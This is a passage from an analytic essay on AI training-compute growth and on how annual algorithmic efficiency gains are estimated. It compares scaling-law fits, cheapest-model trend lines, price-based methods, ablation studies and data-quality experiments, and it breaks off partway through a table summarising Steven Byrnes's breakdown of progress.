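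If runs then stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by spreading a run across several sites or by adding new chips partway through. Epoch AI thinks adding chips during a run is possible with some engineering effort.

### Larger runs and better models

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had taken around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training.

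Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model originally costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the developer can get similar results by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

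OpenAI could in theory have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better result. But post-training a reasoning model means running it repeatedly on practice problems, which takes longer and costs more when the model is large. It also requires many good practice problems, which take time to design. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic in coding, and chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner.

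A shortage of chips also limited the size of training runs. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used perhaps half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He expected nobody to do a run of that size until 2027. GPT-6 may have come close to that size a few months before 2027.

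Epoch AI did not think the savings could last. By one estimate, post-training compute for reasoning was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and scaling it further would then cost as much as scaling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, and the reports about GPT-6 suggest that it did.

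Meanwhile, the best models were no longer necessarily the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some models did get much larger, but they weren't always better. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than twice GPT-4's training compute and did not clearly beat its smaller competitors.

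McCandlish's statement indicates that the gap persisted into 2026. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, more than three years later. Compute therefore grew by a factor of at most about 1.6 a year for models that, according to Anthropic, were pushing the frontier. Kaplan, quoted by 机器之心, argued that a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

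Anthropic has an interest in the argument, because it was made during a debate over how to limit AI development, but the record supports the basic point. The size of a model's training run was a good guide to its capability until about 2024 and has been a poor one since. Anyone forecasting capability from the fivefold yearly growth in training compute has to explain why the best models of the last two years have not followed that trend.

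Reasoning models also make it harder to define training compute. Developers can use a large model to write practice material for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. If it should, some models that look efficient took more compute than they appear to have.

### Final runs and research compute

Before a final training run, a developer pays for compute to test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from documents the companies filed before listing their shares in Hong Kong. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier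 Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The cost of the final runs is an estimate in all three cases. Denain and Wu started from the FLOP in Epoch AI's database and converted them to dollars:

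cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The estimates assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training, since the two Chinese companies' chips have slower memory and connections than H100s. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share drops to about 12%, close to the other two.

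These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of its FLOP, still a small minority.

The growth rate of final runs would fairly indicate how fast research compute is growing if final runs took a constant share of it, but nobody has a data series that shows whether they do. OpenAI's spending suggests they don't. It was on course to spend $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024, even though its 2025 flagship model took less training compute than the one before it. Most of the extra money must have gone into experiments, synthetic data and other work that counts of final runs leave out. Developers also rely on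 that work to find ways to train better models with less compute.

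## Algorithmic efficiency: how it is estimated and why the estimates range so widely

Nobody directly observes how much training compute better methods save. A developer would have to train a model as good as today's best using 2020 methods and measure the extra compute, which would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. Analysts instead infer the saving from the training compute, capability and release date of existing models. If later models reach the same capability with less compute, analysts attribute the difference to better methods. Their estimates include gains from better training data, because they can't separate those from gains in algorithms using only these three facts.

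Only a model's release date is reliably known. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to track capability for long, so the estimates disagree. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates for language models at efficiency gains of 3x to 60x a year. After two years, a given capability would need a ninth of the original compute at the low end of that range and less than a three-thousandth at the high end.

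### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest method starts with a fixed level of capability. The analyst finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the rate. With only two models, the calculation is:

annual gain = (compute of earlier model ÷ compute of later model)^(1 ÷ years between them)

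If one model took 10^24 FLOP to train and another matched it two years later with 10^23, the gain is a factor of 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, per year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated efficiency gains in image recognition. They took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the target. They then trained AlexNet and more than a dozen later designs to that level and counted the operations each needed. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which dates from 2012, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year.

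Hernandez and Brown knew the exact compute of most of these runs because they did the training themselves, but their estimate still depended on small choices. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its makers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that lowers the annual gain only from 1.7-fold to 1.6-fold, but over one year, the same discrepancy would change it by almost half.

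The choice of task affects the estimate more. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 design on a translation test, a reduction of 3.9 times per year.

Analysts of language models mostly have to work with models that other people trained. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match the performance of three models released between 2019 and 2021 fell. It fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for Megatron-LM, 3.3 for Gopher and 4.1 for GPT-2. They did not trust the method enough to use it for their main result.

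Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and got much higher rates. Epoch AI lists his median as 16 times a year. The figure of 60 at the top of the published range is a weighted average of the same estimates, one of which was 30,000 times a year. An outlier like that raises an average much more than a median. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

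Such outliers arise when two developers with different methods release models close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. By the formula above, that is a 244-million-fold (5^12) efficiency gain per year. OpenAI's training methods had probably been more efficient than xAI's for some time, so the fivefold difference does not measure one month's progress.

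The method also counts only the model with the lowest estimated compute at each performance level, so an estimate that is far too low can set the trend, while one that is far too high usually drops out. This minimum tends to be more extreme when more models are included. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tracked the least compute used to reach a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold between January 2023 and March 2025, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold over the same period, or at least 60-fold a year.

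### A scaling law with a date in it

The other approach uses every model in the dataset instead of only the cheapest. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Ho and colleagues began with a standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants to fit.

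They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more as time passes, at a steady exponential rate:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the annual growth rates of "effective" parameters and data. Putting these into the scaling law gives:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

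Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If better methods increase effective N and effective D exponentially at annual rates a and b, the rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

Ho and colleagues fitted the law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on three standard text collections. (Their preferred version leaves out E, which the data could not pin down.) The fit gives the products αa and βb, so each has to be divided by its exponent:

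a = 0.004 ÷ 0.068 = 0.06

b = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90

annual gain = e^(0.06 + 0.90) = 2.6

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a median estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to growth of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

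The study establishes the total amount of progress much better than it establishes how much came from using parameters better and how much from using data better. These coefficients seem to attribute nearly all of it to data, but neither a nor b is statistically different from zero, so the study can't support that conclusion. When Ho and colleagues refitted the law to resampled data, the shares attributed to parameters and data shifted back and forth while the total stayed positive.

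The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave nearly the same median, 7.8 months, but a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.6 to 256 times a year. Epoch AI now lists the study's interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, after an update to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes the study as finding 2 to 6 times a year, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

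The central rate implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. The long-run total is therefore an extrapolation, though larger savings may be missing simply because nobody in 2014 trained a language model large enough to compare.

### From predicting text to passing tests

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of capability, and it misses most of what post-training adds. Benchmarks test more useful skills, but many become too easy for new models within a year or two. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores across 179 models. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the method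 puts all the models on one scale, even pairs that were never tested on the same benchmark.

They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + q

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute when methods are held fixed, and q is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, efficiency improved each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

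The estimate depends almost entirely on k. To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes built with the same methods. They had three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The original LLaMA family gives an efficiency gain of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. A lower k raises the estimate because it leaves more of the improvement for better methods to explain and makes each unit of that improvement worth more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it.

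They also tried several other methods on the same dataset:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope k from the three Llama families | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| The same, tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 3 to 40× |
| Slope k from all models, ignoring dates | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5× |
| Compute and date fitted together by least squares | 20× | 7 to 40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× | 2 to 400× |

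The sevenfold gap between 2.7 and 20 shows the main statistical problem. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a fit that ignores dates attributes the gains from both to compute and underestimates progress in methods. Including date in the fit should correct this, but compute and date are so closely correlated that the data contain little information about their separate effects.

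Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that it grows as the 0.454th power of effective compute, which implies that effective compute grew by a factor of 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14, a year. Growth in training compute accounts for a factor of about 4, and the remaining factor of roughly 3.5 is their estimate of algorithmic progress, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. The exponent comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so this estimate has the same weakness as the previous one.

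### Falling prices

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic efficiency from prices, without using training compute. If better methods let a smaller model do the same work, the price of that work should fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. This is fairer than comparing prices per token, because reasoning models use many more tokens to answer a question.

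The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that came from competition between sellers and some from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights, which any company can offer, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, which gave an estimate for algorithmic efficiency of about 3 times a year.

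*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the exact figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The calculation assumes hardware price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Using Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.49 would lower the result to 2.8, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

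The rate varied much more with the score, so an average of about 3-fold a year covers a wide range. The cost of matching the best models on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the weakest fell only 1.7-fold. Both GPQA figures include proprietary models and hardware gains.

This estimate is valuable because an error in Epoch AI's compute figures would not affect it. But it measures the efficiency of running a model, and training efficiency can improve at a different rate. For example, a developer may train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheaper to run, which lowers the price without reducing the training compute.

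### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two OpenAI models provides a check that needs little statistics. GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025), a small model with downloadable weights, took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that preceded MMLU-Pro. Since their training compute is similar, better methods must account for the gap.

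Epoch AI converted the gap into a compute saving by looking at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It used that relationship to estimate how much compute a model of the older kind would need to match gpt-oss-20b. The saving averages 2 to 5 times a year over the period between the two releases.

Over 5.2 years, those rates compound to a factor of between 37 and 4,300. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so an older-style model would have needed roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b. The lower figure is about half of GPT-4's training compute, and the upper figure is about equal to that of the largest runs of 2026.

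The estimate from this comparison could be too low or too high. OpenAI's methods improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the relationship between compute and scores already includes some algorithmic progress, which makes the estimate too low. But gpt-oss-20b generates reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from computation that the training figure leaves out, which makes the estimate too high.

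### When the best developers train bigger or smaller models

The 2024 scaling law assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given moment, but Mertens and colleagues estimated that some use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that such differences can bias the result upward or downward, depending on whether the more efficient developers train larger or smaller models than their rivals.

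In an invented example, two developers each release one model a year. Both triple their efficiency every year, so the true rate of improvement is a factor of 3 per year. The larger developer uses ten times as much compute as the smaller one and is twice as efficient.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency (hidden) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, year 1 | 10^24 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 |
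| Large developer, year 1 | 10^25 | 2 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Small developer, year 2 | 10^25 | 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Large developer, year 2 | 10^26 | 6 | 6 × 10^26 |

The models' scores depend on effective compute, but the analyst sees only the scores, the training compute and the dates. Within each year, the model with 10 times the compute performs as if it had 20 times. The analyst attributes the whole difference to compute and so overestimates its effect. Two of the models used 10^25 FLOP, and the later one has only 1.5 times the effective compute of the earlier one. The analyst in effect treats a 20-fold difference in effective compute as a 10-fold difference in training compute, and therefore estimates the compute saving as 10^(log 1.5 ÷ log 20), or 1.4, when the true rate is 3.

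Suppose instead that the small developer is more efficient, again by a factor of two. The model with 10 times the compute then performs as if it had only 5 times as much, so the analyst underestimates how much compute improves performance. At 10^25 FLOP the later model is ahead by a factor of 6, which the analyst interprets as a compute saving of 10^(log 6 ÷ log 5), or 13. The same true rate can therefore produce an estimate of 1.4 or 13.

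Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates of the 2024 study, in which data efficiency truly grew 45% a year. The estimated growth was only 16.5% when efficiency had a moderate positive correlation with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much developers differ.

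Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments that hold the methods fixed, other researchers have put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. Since b equals 0.036 divided by β, the experimental value would cut b from 0.90 to 0.10, and effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.2 a year instead of 2.6. Whitfill describes this as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of model sizes in their data probably explains the difference.

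The correlation could be positive or negative. Companies with the biggest datasets often have the best engineers, but a company with better methods can beat its competitors with a smaller model. The second pattern looks more common lately, since Anthropic was pushing the frontier in 2026 with runs below 10^26 FLOP while others trained much larger models. If so, estimates from recent data are more likely to be too high than too low.

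Mertens and colleagues address part of the problem with a regression on 809 models that includes a separate term for each major developer, so lasting differences between companies no longer distort the trend. They found that gains shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual growth factor is about 3.5. This is close to the older estimate, so differences between companies may matter less than Whitfill feared. But efficiency also varies widely among one company's models. The top tenth are at least 41 times as efficient as the bottom tenth, and the regression doesn't show whether the company gave its better methods more compute or less.

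### Too few models and worn-out tests

Most of these estimates come from few observations. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study included ten trend lines fitted to the cheapest models, each within a narrow band of capability. One band gave an estimate of 400× per year, while a partly overlapping band gave 10×. No band contained more than 12 models, and even fewer were cheap enough to help determine the trend line.

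Estimates range widely partly because benchmarks saturate. Once models score close to 100%, a large improvement in capability barely changes the score, so an analyst can follow any one test for only a couple of years. Combining benchmarks makes the series longer, but it requires assuming that a single number can describe capability. This is only partly true, since Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

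Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. A model that scores higher because it was trained on similar questions looks more efficient without being more useful. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with results on benchmarks they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, a gap that chance could easily explain.

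Even a gap that small would matter, because with k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If the inflation were equal across models, the rate would not change. But if the whole gap had opened within a single year, that year's true gain would be threefold instead of sixfold.

### Ho's best guess

The main estimates, all as gains per year, are:

| Source | Data | Central estimate | Interval |
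|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3× (later 1.5 to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6, 10 or 20× | 1 to 400× across methods |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019 to 2025 | 3.5× | 2 to 37× |
| Scher | Benchmark index, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60× | 2 to 200× (80%, around a guess of 20) |
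| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices, 2024 to 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5 to 6.8× (90%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5× | None calculated here |

Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. He accepts that his 2024 model wrongly treated all developers as equal, and calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different methods all lead to that conclusion, as do individual cases such as gpt-oss-20b. His best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

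Ho's guess is higher than most of the central estimates mainly because it includes post-training. The 2024 study left post-training out, and the other estimates capture only some of it. Reasoning training alone cut the compute needed on some tests roughly tenfold, so a rate of 3 times a year for all of training would probably be too low for the years around its introduction. But hardly any public data exist on post-training compute. Anthropic once put the gain from post-training at 3 times a year, which multiplied by 3 for pre-training would make 9. That figure was informal, and Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

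The agreement on a factor of about 3 a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the studies use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and in all of those studies it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The price-based estimate is the most independent, but it measures something slightly different. Together, the estimates make it very likely that efficiency at least doubles each year, but they aren't precise enough to show whether the factor is 3 or 10.

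Newer papers have not narrowed the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10, and warns that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, also relies on earlier estimates. Nearly all the underlying data end in 2025, before OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling much faster. If better methods caused much of that acceleration, the current rate of efficiency gains could be well above the historical one.

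## Whether algorithmic efficiency has a single rate

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that better methods give the same gain at every scale. A single annual rate is meaningful only if that is true. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, each improvement would then move the whole curve to the left without changing its slope. If an improvement makes the curve steeper instead, its gain grows with compute, and the measured rate depends on how large the models are and which older method the analyst compares them with.

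### When the slope changes

In experiments, loss usually falls with training compute C along a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

E is again the loss that always remains, and A and α depend on the training method. Suppose a new method with compute C reaches the same loss as an old method with compute G × C. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute efficiency gain:

G = (A_old ÷ A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

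If both methods have the same α, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has a larger α, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these constants for a modern Transformer and for the older LSTM. They found an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, with A at 86.2 and 39.7. The gain therefore rises by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute:

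| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6× |
| 3 × 10^16 | 23× |
| 10^18 | 90× |
| 10^21 | 1,300× |
| 2 × 10^23 | 10,000× |

Gundlach and colleagues reported gains of 6.3 and 26 at the two smallest scales. Their runs ranged from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

### Many small improvements and two large ones

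Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. They began with ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the model with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters (SGD to AdamW) | 1.87× |
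| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer way to encode word order (sinusoidal to rotary) | 1.44× |
| Newer activation function (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from rescaling, word order and the activation function gives a factor of 3.43. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all three changes and the newer schedule together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Combining separately published improvements can badly overstate total progress.

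These results account for less than a tenfold saving. Most of the rest comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. The gains from both changes grow with scale. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, so that ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction reduces the compute needed by only 20% at 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of more than nine at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

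They took 2 × 10^23 FLOP as the compute frontier in 2025, from the trend across notable models. (The largest runs used far more.) At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold:

846 (Transformer) × 9.5 (Chinchilla) × 1.33 (small improvements) × 2 (mixture-of-experts) ≈ 21,400

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the paper takes its estimate of their efficiency gain, a factor of 2, from other studies. It attributes 91% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and Chinchilla. All the other improvements together still multiply efficiency by about 2.7.

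Gundlach and colleagues originally estimated a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of 2.23 a year. The older study's rate, which they give as a factor of 2.83 a year, would produce a gain of about 93,000-fold over the same eleven years, roughly 13 times as much. They report only a threefold gap because they compare their total with the 22,000-fold saving, which the older rate reaches in under ten years. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. It puts the Transformer's measured gain at 7.9-fold, rising to 29-fold, and the share from the two large changes at 88%.

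### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The main objection is that Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves from 10^18 FLOP to more than 10^23, although the gap between the slopes could change at larger scales. Anson Ho's Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating". The experiments were small because the team had little computing power. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips.

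The revised paper responds by testing how much the total gain depends on the slopes. If the true gap between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. Changing the slopes without requiring that match gives a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but those curves also predict different losses at scales the experiments covered. The Transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of the gain in every case.

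That test does not address the possibility that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might scale better, just as the SGD optimizer was long thought to be much worse than its rivals for training Transformers until someone found settings that closed most of the gap. However, an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

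The changes that look independent of scale may still partly depend on it. The revised paper gives a slope of 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Yet the published fits imply that the combined gain from all the later improvements would roughly double between 10^16 and 10^23 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one giving a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

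If efficiency gains depend on scale, some measured progress can come from building larger models, without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with no other changes. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Forethought calculated that the 21,400-fold gain would shrink to 155-fold if training compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. The annual gain would fall from about 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

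Scale dependence cannot explain all of the recent progress, because models kept improving while training compute barely grew. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for that improvement.

### Better data

A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce such a gain, since the two designs are not that different.

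Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the difference comes from the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. He admits he has no detailed evidence and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

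*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study by Patel and Han, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with public datasets from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, or 1.51 times per year, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, or 1.24 times per year.

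With both improvements together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains, as it was in the ablations.

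The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for large models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page wastes some of it, while a large one can learn from a much wider mix. *InfoLaw* (2026) supports this with a formula for choosing training data. Small models and short runs do best with a high share of high-quality data, while larger models and longer runs do better with more variety. Forethought cites another paper for the claim that filtering helps at small scale but that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

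Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues new model designs, because the main benefit of many of these designs was to make very large training runs possible. They also did not test synthetic data or expert-written data, which developers now spend heavily on. Their result is good evidence that data mattered more than design for small models, but it does not show which matters more at 10^26 FLOP.

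Their largest runs were ten times the size of Gundlach and colleagues', but their oldest recipe was already a Transformer, so they did not retest the comparison with LSTMs. The two studies also measure success differently. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, which barely reflects the benefit of data chosen to improve mathematics or coding. The gap left by their estimate is therefore weak evidence of how much improvements in data have contributed.

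### Distillation and post-training

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and took 3% of the compute to train. This looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Training on synthetic data can leave compute uncounted in the same way.

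Whether savings from distillation count as progress depends on the question. A company that wants to copy an existing capability can often distill it from existing models and save compute. But a developer at the frontier has no better model to distill from. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without making better ones possible at 10^25 FLOP. His 2025 study left out known distilled models for a related reason, although developers often do not disclose which models they distilled.

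Post-training improves models, but the gains are hard to measure because so little data is public. Epoch AI lists an estimate that individual techniques usually improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Converting such figures into an annual rate requires knowing how often new techniques appear and how much they overlap.

These gains probably depend on scale too. Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never gets one has little to learn from. Forethought also cites studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. It considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because no one has measured how much compute reasoning training saves at different scales, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

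### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to break down the progress since 2018. He says he wrote it quickly and is not an expert on training language models, so his numbers are informed guesses.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm, beyond a well-configured Transformer | Probably under 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year |
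| Handling longer documents | Very important, but no number |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
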